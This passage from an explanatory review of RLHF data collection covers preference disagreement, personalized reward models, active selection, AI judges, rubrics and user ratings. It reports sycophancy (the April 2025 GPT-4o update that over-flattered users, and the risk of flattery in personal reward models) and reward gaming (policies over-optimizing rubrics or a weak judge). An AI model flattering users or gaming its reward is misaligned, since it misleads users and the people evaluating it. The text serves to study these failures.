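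The correction is less reliable when people disagree strongly. If half of people prefer A by 3 units and the other half prefer B by 1, the average preference for A is again 1 unit. The ordinary method gives 0.45, which is 0.55 too low, and the corrected method gives 1.40, which is 0.40 too high.

With a label from every type of user on every comparison, a team can recover the average exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are

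P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the types' gaps)

In the last example, both types choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. The ratio is 7.4, or e², so the gaps add up to 2 and average 1. But the types agree on only 29% of comparisons, and this method throws away the rest.

That waste is unavoidable when a policy is trained directly on preferences, without a reward model, as in DPO. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any such loss that is consistent (meaning that it would find the best policy with unlimited data) must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. A method that learns from disputed comparisons uses its labels more efficiently but may settle on the wrong policy. With many types, a consistent loss can use very few comparisons. If each of ten types were equally likely to prefer either response, independently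 of the others, all ten would agree on only one comparison in 512.

The researchers tested the consistent loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of labeler, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The share of test pairs on which the trained model agreed with the average score rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct training, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. They built the training set by drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so these gains don't account for the discarded labels.

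A team can avoid the conflict by training a reward model for each type, relabeling the comparisons with the models' average scores, and training directly on the relabeled comparisons. This uses all the original labels, but the team has to know the types and train and store several reward models.

### Learning each person's preferences

An average score still gives everyone the same policy. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, let the score depend on who is asking, without requiring predefined groups. One part of their system, the encoder, reads a few of a person's comparisons and turns them into a short list of numbers, z, that summarizes the person's tastes. The reward model then scores each response using z:

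P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

The encoder outputs a probability distribution over z because a few comparisons can't fully determine a person's tastes. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes the KL divergence between that distribution and a fixed normal distribution. The penalty discourages the encoder from giving each person an idiosyncratic code that would be useless for anyone new.

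To test the method, Poddar and colleagues created two artificial users from a public dataset that rated each response separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One user always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one, and the researchers removed the pairs on which they agreed. A small GPT-2 reward model trained with the new method predicted the users' choices 74.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model. The ordinary model could not have done much better, because any fixed ranking of a remaining pair is right for one user and wrong for the other. With four artificial users, the new method's accuracy fell to 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the ordinary model.

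Artificial users never contradict themselves by accident, but the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* picked their usual favorite only about 80% of the time. Poddar and colleagues imagine users answering two to eight survey questions. If there were just two types of user and every question separated them perfectly, two answers this noisy would identify a person's type 80% of the time, and eight would do so 97% of the time. Real tastes don't fall into two types, so more questions would probably be necessary. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number required in simulated robot tasks, but Poddar and colleagues did not try this with language models.

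The *PluriHarms* results are better evidence that individual differences are worth modeling, because they come from real people.

The main objection to personalization is that it can lead to flattery. With pooled labels, a user who likes agreeable answers shares a reward model with people who don't, but a personal reward model can learn that this user prefers agreement. The encoder's only input is the user's choices, so it can't distinguish a harmless taste for short answers from a wish to have mistaken beliefs confirmed. The experiment with two artificial users had a version of this problem, because success for the user who preferred helpfulness meant learning to score the less honest response higher.

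A developer could personalize length, format and tone but leave factual accuracy and refusals to a common reward model, for the reasons Shirali and colleagues give in favor of a shared policy. Personalizing those features would cover many of the disputes Zhang and colleagues found, since disputes over style were the most common. But the boundary isn't always clear. For example, leaving out a caveat shortens an answer but can also make it misleading.

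### Agreeing on a rule before labeling

Refusals and political questions often require one policy for everyone, even when labelers disagree. A developer can settle the dispute before labeling starts by writing a rule, such as "on contested political questions, describe the main positions without endorsing one". Labelers then judge which response follows the rule better instead of which one they prefer. If the rule is clear, most of the remaining disagreement is error, which a pooled reward model handles fairly well.

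As with the separate questions in *Safe RLHF*, the developer rather than the labelers then decides how to make trade-offs, so it matters who writes the rule.

Developers have experimented with asking the public how models should behave. For Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out rules for its models. Such projects take relatively little of people's time. If 1,000 participants each spend an hour, they use as much time as 15,000 comparisons at 4 minutes each, and the resulting rules can guide many rounds of labeling.

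Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance can bypass disagreement and impose a narrow set of values. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly worry that consensus methods may leave marginalized groups underrepresented. For example, if a rule needs 70% support and a minority making up 20% of voters unanimously opposes it, the rule still passes if 88% of the other voters support it. Requiring a majority within each group would block the rule, but then someone has to define the groups.

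People may also agree on a rule but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone might vote for "Be respectful", but labelers could still disagree about whether a particular joke is acceptable. The team would then again have to choose how to combine their labels. But a rule can allow more than one answer. For example, labelers could accept either 1957 or 1963 as the date of Malaysia's independence if the response explains which event it means. Chua and colleagues argue for preserving every defensible answer in this way, although they did not train a reward model to do it.

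### What each approach costs in labels

| Approach | Must the data link labels to a person or type? | Several labels on each comparison? | Several labels from each person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | No | No | No |
| Vote shares or margins | No | Yes | No |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Yes, to a person | No | Yes |
| Shirali and colleagues, corrected DPO | Yes, to a person | No | At least two |
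| Shirali and colleagues, consistent loss | Yes, to a type | One from every type | No |
| Variational preference learning | Yes, to a person | No | Yes, including a few from each new user |
| Written rules | No | No | No, but people must first agree on the rules |

Vote shares are the clearest example of how preserving disagreement takes up labeling time. Padmakumar and colleagues sampled ten votes per comparison from a language model. Collecting ten human votes on each of 100,000 comparisons would take about 67,000 hours at 4.0 minutes per vote. A team of 40 would need 42 weeks, instead of 4 for one vote per comparison, and by then the policy would have changed enough to make many of the comparisons out of date. Even ten votes would measure opinion only roughly, with a standard error of 16 percentage points in the vote share if people are evenly split.

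A team limited to 100,000 labels could instead collect five votes on each of 20,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling of the number of comparisons. At that rate, having a fifth as many comparisons would lower accuracy by about 2.6 points, minus whatever the repeated votes add.

Linking labels to people is much cheaper, because the team only has to keep an anonymous identifier with each label. If 40 labelers make 100,000 comparisons, each makes 2,500 on average, far more than these methods need to learn one person's tastes. But the team lacks a variety of people. If 10% of the public holds a view, about four of the 40 labelers would hold it, and possibly none.

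Hiring more labelers to do fewer comparisons each solves this problem but adds training time. At an hour of training per person, going from 40 labelers to 1,000 adds 960 hours. This increases the labeler hours needed for 100,000 single labels by about 14%, much less than a second vote on every comparison would. Supervising 1,000 people who each make 100 comparisons would also be harder, and some fields don't have 1,000 qualified labelers to hire.

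A team can also collect repeated votes only on prompts where disagreement is likely to reflect values, such as contested political questions and borderline refusals. If these make up a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons, collecting five votes on each instead of one would add 40,000 labels, or about 2,700 hours. Doing the same for every comparison would add about 27,000 hours.

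## Deciding which judgments still need a person

A team that wants several labels on contested comparisons can free up time by using labelers less elsewhere. It can choose comparisons more carefully, have a language model do some of the labeling, or replace individual judgments with written criteria, automatic checks or users' ratings. However, some of these methods save time by skipping the comparisons people disagree on, and others settle the disagreement without asking anyone.

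### Choosing which comparisons to label

A label teaches a reward model little if the model could already predict it, so active selection looks for comparisons whose outcome is still uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a wide margin of error is not enough to make a comparison worth labeling. Suppose a reward model has estimated the score gap between the two summaries in each of three pairs:

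| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible range | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 ± 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Second | 0.2 ± 0.8 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 |

The first pair has the widest range, but every value in it favors the same summary, so another label could only refine the estimate of how far that summary leads. For each pair, the simpler of Zhao and Jun's two algorithms subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error. It then selects the pair with the highest result for labeling, in this case the second.

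They prove that this can save many labels in an artificial case with d unrelated questions, where the true gap is a small number ε for one question and 1 for the rest. Always labeling the pair with the widest range takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 questions and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The proof assumes that one set of preferences generates all the labels. If 52% of people prefer A and 48% prefer B, finding the majority preference using labels on that pair alone takes roughly 2,400 labels, or 160 hours at 4 minutes each. A real reward model would need fewer because it also learns from similar pairs. The rule can therefore use much of the labeling budget on the most evenly divided questions, just to learn which side is slightly larger. Those labels would be more useful to a team that records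 who made them, because it could fit separate scores for different groups.

Modern RLHF has used active selection from the start. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons on which several reward models disagreed, but Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) note in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that this made results worse on some tasks. Their own method doesn't need several models because it estimates uncertainty only in the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 parameters.

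Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrow from Swiss chess tournaments, which pair players with similar running scores. They gave 100 items hidden values and used a formula to decide each comparison, so no person or model made the judgments. Their best version, which favors pairs with close to even odds, used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with Bradley-Terry scores needed more than 17,500 to rank the items more accurately than this version did.

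This is a large reduction in comparisons, but few labeling teams face this problem. The 100 items form only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons would cover each pair more than three times on average. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, and most datasets have between two and nine responses per prompt, which is too few for a long tournament. The team also has to wait for the results of one round before it can choose pairs for the next. The simulation gives each item a single true value, so a close result never comes from people with opposite tastes.

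### Close calls or clear differences

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested selection on real text, but with a language model as the labeler. For each prompt, they collected responses from a pool of 30 open models. A reward model predicted each response's score and how uncertain that score was, and a selection rule picked two responses. The labeler then rated both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won.

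They used the resulting datasets to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's gain is the average over four benchmarks.

| How the two responses were chosen | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
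| One from a large model, one from a small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For training the policy, choosing the most uncertain pair worked worse than choosing one at random. For the reward model, the two methods' test scores differed by less than 0.02, which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Choosing the pair with the largest plausible gap worked much better for both the policy and the reward model. The researchers suggest that the policy gets a cleaner signal from a pair with a clear difference than from two similarly strong answers.

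The rules that select for large gaps needed only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs to train a better policy than 60,000 randomly chosen pairs did. At 4 minutes per pair, that would be about 330 to 670 labeler hours instead of 4,000. The reduction was smaller for the reward model, which needed 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. The policy results also depend heavily on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, which accounted for over two thirds of the largest-gap rule's advantage over random selection.

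The dataset in the last row of the table was built without labels, on the assumption that the 32-billion-parameter model in a family writes a better response than the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Training on it gave the best policy and by far the worst reward model, so a dataset that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other.

Selecting for large gaps reduces disagreement, whereas selecting close calls increases it. People mostly agree when one response is much better, so the dataset will contain few disputes, and a reward model trained on it will learn little about the responses that divide people. The labels also look more reliable than they would on ordinary comparisons.

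Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Actively choosing which response pairs to label had no consistent advantage over choosing at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on fresh responses from the current policy, using labels from reward models or versions of GPT-5. Their active method selected the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward that DPO implies.

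The two studies selected from different kinds of responses. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's, while the responses in the other experiment all came from the same policy and probably differed less. Oh and colleagues offer a related explanation, that responses from the current policy are already informative enough for a random sample to work well. Their method did help in one case. On harmlessness, with two of the judges, the random runs of Gemma-2B, a small model, lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks, while the active runs lost almost nothing. The losses varied widely between the random runs.

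So the case for active selection is weakest when a team refreshes its labels with on-policy data. None of these experiments tested active selection with human labelers, where each comparison avoided saves minutes of work and may justify a slow selection algorithm. Until someone runs that test, random selection is a reasonable default, and it also gives an unbiased estimate of how often labelers disagree.

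### Having a model label everything first

*RLTHF* keeps all the comparisons but asks people about only a few of them. It assumes that a general-purpose language model gets the easy comparisons right and that a reward model can find many of its mistakes. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads a description of the task and the criteria for a good response, then labels every comparison.
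2. The team trains a reward model on these labels and sorts the comparisons by how strongly the reward model supports each label.
3. It keeps the labels with strong support and reverses the ones that the reward model strongly contradicts. People label a batch of comparisons that the reward model contradicts less strongly.
4. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the best-supported model labels, leaves out the doubtful ones in between, and returns to the second step.

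For example, suppose GPT-4o preferred response A. If the reward model scores A 3 points above B, the label stays. If it scores A 4 points below B, the team reverses the label without human review. If it scores A only 1 point below B, a person decides. Human labels count four times in training because there are so few of them.

The researchers ran this loop on a quarter of each dataset, and in each round people labeled another 1% of the full dataset. The final reward model then relabeled everything.

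| Labels | Accuracy, Anthropic's comparisons | Accuracy, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| With human labels on 6% or 7% of the data | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| New reward model trained on the relabeled dataset | 91.8% | 89.6% |

At 4 minutes per label, people would need about 640 hours to label six percent of Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons (about 9,700), compared with 10,700 hours for the whole set. Per human label, the loop raised accuracy 16 times as much as choosing comparisons at random on Anthropic's data, and 5 times as much on the summaries.

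But "accuracy" here means agreement with the altered labels mentioned earlier, not with the labelers' original choices. 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of the Reddit ones had been reversed to match a reward model trained on the full set. The altered labels were also used in place of answers from the people in the loop, so nobody labeled anything new.

If the final reward model's errors fall evenly on altered and unaltered labels, 91.8% accuracy means that it matches roughly 71% of the original choices (0.918 × 0.75 + 0.082 × 0.25). The same calculation gives 74% for the summaries. These figures are respectable but ordinary, since the final reward model that Bai and colleagues trained matched 67% to 74% of labelers' choices, depending on the data.

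The experiment therefore shows that 6% or 7% of the labels can recover a pattern that a reward model had already extracted from all of them. Real labelers would be less helpful, because the loop sends them the hardest comparisons, where people agree least, and then counts each answer four times. *RLTHF* acknowledges that this makes wrong human labels more likely to spread through later rounds, and its experiment used altered labels partly to avoid that problem.

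The small human share still mattered. With GPT-4o mini as the first labeler and no human labels, accuracy started at about 75% on both datasets and was still there after five rounds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels for Anthropic's data beat the starting model only 49.2% of the time. The win rate was 58.1% with the labels after the loop, 51.0% with the original human labels, and 55.7% with the altered ones.

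This process removes most disagreement, because it gives every comparison a single label that fits the dominant pattern. A team could instead use the same sorting to send the contradicted comparisons to several people and record how their judgments split.

### Asking people when the model is unsure

Another way to decide which cases need a person is to use the model's own uncertainty. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with real people in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where the task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A fact-checking model split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence.

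They also paid 475 people to check the same 1,918 sentences, which yielded about 5.5 usable ratings per sentence. The participants had passed a general screening but were not selected for fact-checking skill. High-quality human ratings served as the correct answers.

| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 where the model was least sure |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% | |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
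| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Model, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The people were less accurate than the model overall, but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. Letting them decide those 280 sentences corrected about 30 more answers than it made wrong. This took about 61 hours at the measured speed of 25 ratings an hour, or two hours for each additional correct answer. Checking everything would have taken 420 hours. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure it.

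Only 111 of the model's roughly 236 mistakes were among the 280 sentences. The model was more confident about the other 125, so no person would have seen them. Sending the remaining sentences to the same participants would not have helped, because their majority was right on about 82% of them and the model on 92%. To find confident mistakes, a team needs more accurate checkers, and it can give them a random sample.

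Better tools also help. When participants saw the search results and quotations the model had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that they got about 85% of the 280 sentences right. Showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. As people became more practiced, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help made it worse.

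This method suits questions with a right answer. On questions of values, a model's confidence doesn't measure how much people agree. If the model answers a contested political question the same way in all 50 runs, its confidence is 100%, even if the public is evenly split. If people saw only the uncertain cases, no one would review that answer. For such questions, a team has to use the topic or past disagreement among people to decide which comparisons to send to labelers.

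### Replacing labelers with a model

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used a language model to choose between responses according to written principles, to make an assistant less harmful. Lee and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) directly with learning from human feedback. A judge model removes most of the labeling delay because it can compare new responses as soon as the policy generates them.

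How well a judge matches people depends on the question and on what counts as a match. GPT-4o matched 74.7% of the altered labels on Anthropic's comparisons and 78.8% on the Reddit summaries. Using the conversion above, that means it matched about 62% and 67% of the original choices, respectively. The true figures are higher if GPT-4o made more of its mistakes on the labels that the researchers had reversed. Anthropic's researchers matched their labelers about 63% of the time, and two labelers of Reddit summaries matched each other 72% of the time. So GPT-4o was roughly as good a substitute as another person on the first dataset and somewhat worse on the second.

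When two people agree on 72% of comparisons, even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match only about 83% of individual labels, the same ceiling as for a vote among people. So a judge's agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same comparisons.

The model may be a better labeler than a person when facts matter and it can look them up, as it was for most of the Gemini sentences. The result would probably be different with trained fact-checkers, but developers, too, have often hired labelers without specialist skills.

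AI judges have biases of their own. *RLTHF* used Claude instead of GPT-4 to compare its policies, because models tend to favor text from their own family and GPT models had supplied the first labels. It also instructed the judge to prefer concise answers, since AI judges are known to favor long ones. Human labelers are biased too, but 40 people don't all share the same biases to the same degree, while a judge repeats its bias in every comparison.

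Training against a weak judge can make a model much worse. Oh and colleagues used a small reward model as both labeler and evaluator. It rated some of their policies better than the starting model more than 90% of the time, but those policies lost over 10 points on general benchmarks. More labels from the same judge can't reveal such a failure, so a team that uses AI feedback still needs people, or at least an independent test, to check the policy.

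A single model judge is consistent but applies one view. Running it many times shows where its answers vary, which may not be where people disagree. Giving it different personas may not solve this either, because the answers of models with further training vary so little. A more promising approach is to ask the judge to estimate what share of people would prefer each response. *Emulate or Estimate?* found that such models did better at this kind of estimate. A team would still have to check the estimates against human votes.

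Developers of open models already rely heavily on labels from models. According to Melikidze and colleagues, Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 were trained using responses that a judge model had scored or ranked. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used pairs of responses, one from a large model and one from a small model, with no judge. These examples show that a developer can build a capable model with few new human comparisons, though the judges themselves learned from human feedback at some point. They don't show what the leading companies do.

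### Writing the criteria once

With a rubric, an expert lists once what a good response to a prompt must contain, and a model grades every response against that list. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, works this way, and doctors wrote its criteria.

Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to compare two legal briefs and two hours to write a rubric for one assignment. If the policy writes 100 briefs for that assignment in each of ten rounds, the same rubric can be used to grade all 1,000, which takes about seven seconds of the lawyer's time per brief. Comparing the briefs in 500 pairs would take 1,000 hours. The rubric also stays useful when the policy changes, unlike comparisons of old briefs.

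The saving depends on whether the grader applies the criteria as the expert would. A criterion like "mentions the filing deadline" is easy to grade, but "makes a persuasive argument" leaves nearly the whole judgment to the model. A policy can also learn to satisfy the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the expert didn't think to list, which is another form of over-optimization. So the expert should occasionally compare new responses without looking at the rubric. If the response the expert prefers often gets the lower rubric score, the rubric needs revising.

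A rubric written by one person hides disagreement between experts, but separate rubrics from several experts make it easier to find. For example, one doctor might give 8 points for naming the warning signs of an emergency and 2 for plain language, while another gives 4 and 6. If one response only names the warning signs and another only uses plain language, the doctors will prefer different responses. An ordinary comparison would record their opposite choices but not the reason for them. The rubrics show that the doctors agree on what matters but disagree about how much weight to give it, which they can then discuss.

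A program can grade some tasks by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, so people are needed only to write the tests and solutions. This is the cheapest signal per response and leaves no room for disagreement about the result, though people can still disagree about whether the test measures what they wanted. Code can pass every test and be hard to maintain, and a correct solution can be useless to a student who can't follow it. A team that trains mostly on automatic checks will need another signal for maintainability and clarity.

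### Learning from users

Users rate responses for free and far outnumber labelers. They also know what they meant by the prompt, which labelers often have to guess. But users who click a rating button may differ from those who don't.

Suppose 30% of users like a chatbot to agree with them and 70% would rather be told when they are wrong. If the first group rates 2% of responses and the second only 0.5%, the first group supplies 63% of the ratings. Collecting ten times as many ratings would leave that share unchanged and make the wrong conclusion, that most users prefer agreement, look more certain. Even a representative group of users can rate a false answer highly if it sounds right, since people often ask questions they can't answer themselves.

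OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the failure but were not its only cause.

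Ratings have an advantage for studying disagreement because an account links them to a person over time. Without paying for any comparisons, a developer could learn that some users consistently prefer short answers, although the risk of flattery is the same as with any personal reward model.

### Matching the method to the judgment

A team can use the time it saves on one kind of judgment to collect more opinions on another. If models and automatic checks can handle 80,000 of 100,000 comparisons, the team can collect five human labels on each of the remaining 20,000 in the time people would have needed to label all 100,000 once. It then learns more about disagreement without spending more on labeling, provided that it doesn't hand the contested comparisons to the model.

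The table applies this to four types of judgment, and many prompts involve more than one. A question about vaccines, for instance, may require a correct fact, a doctor's sense of what to mention, a suitable tone and a position on whether vaccination should be compulsory. It makes sense to judge these separately where possible.

| Type of judgment | What can supply most of the signal | What still needs a person | How to treat disagreement |
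|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | A program, or a model that can search for evidence | Cases where the model is unsure, and a random sample of its confident answers | Look up the answer, because a vote can repeat a shared mistake |
| Expert quality | A model that grades against an expert's rubric | Writing and revising the rubric, and comparing a sample of new responses without it | Have a second expert set the weights independently |
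| Taste | AI feedback for the default style, and users' own choices for adjustments | Repeated choices from the same people, to separate stable tastes from passing ones | Keep the link between choices and people, and let users choose the style |
| Contested value | A rule that people agreed on, where one exists | Several labels per comparison, from people with different views | Record the split and decide openly whose preference the model will follow |
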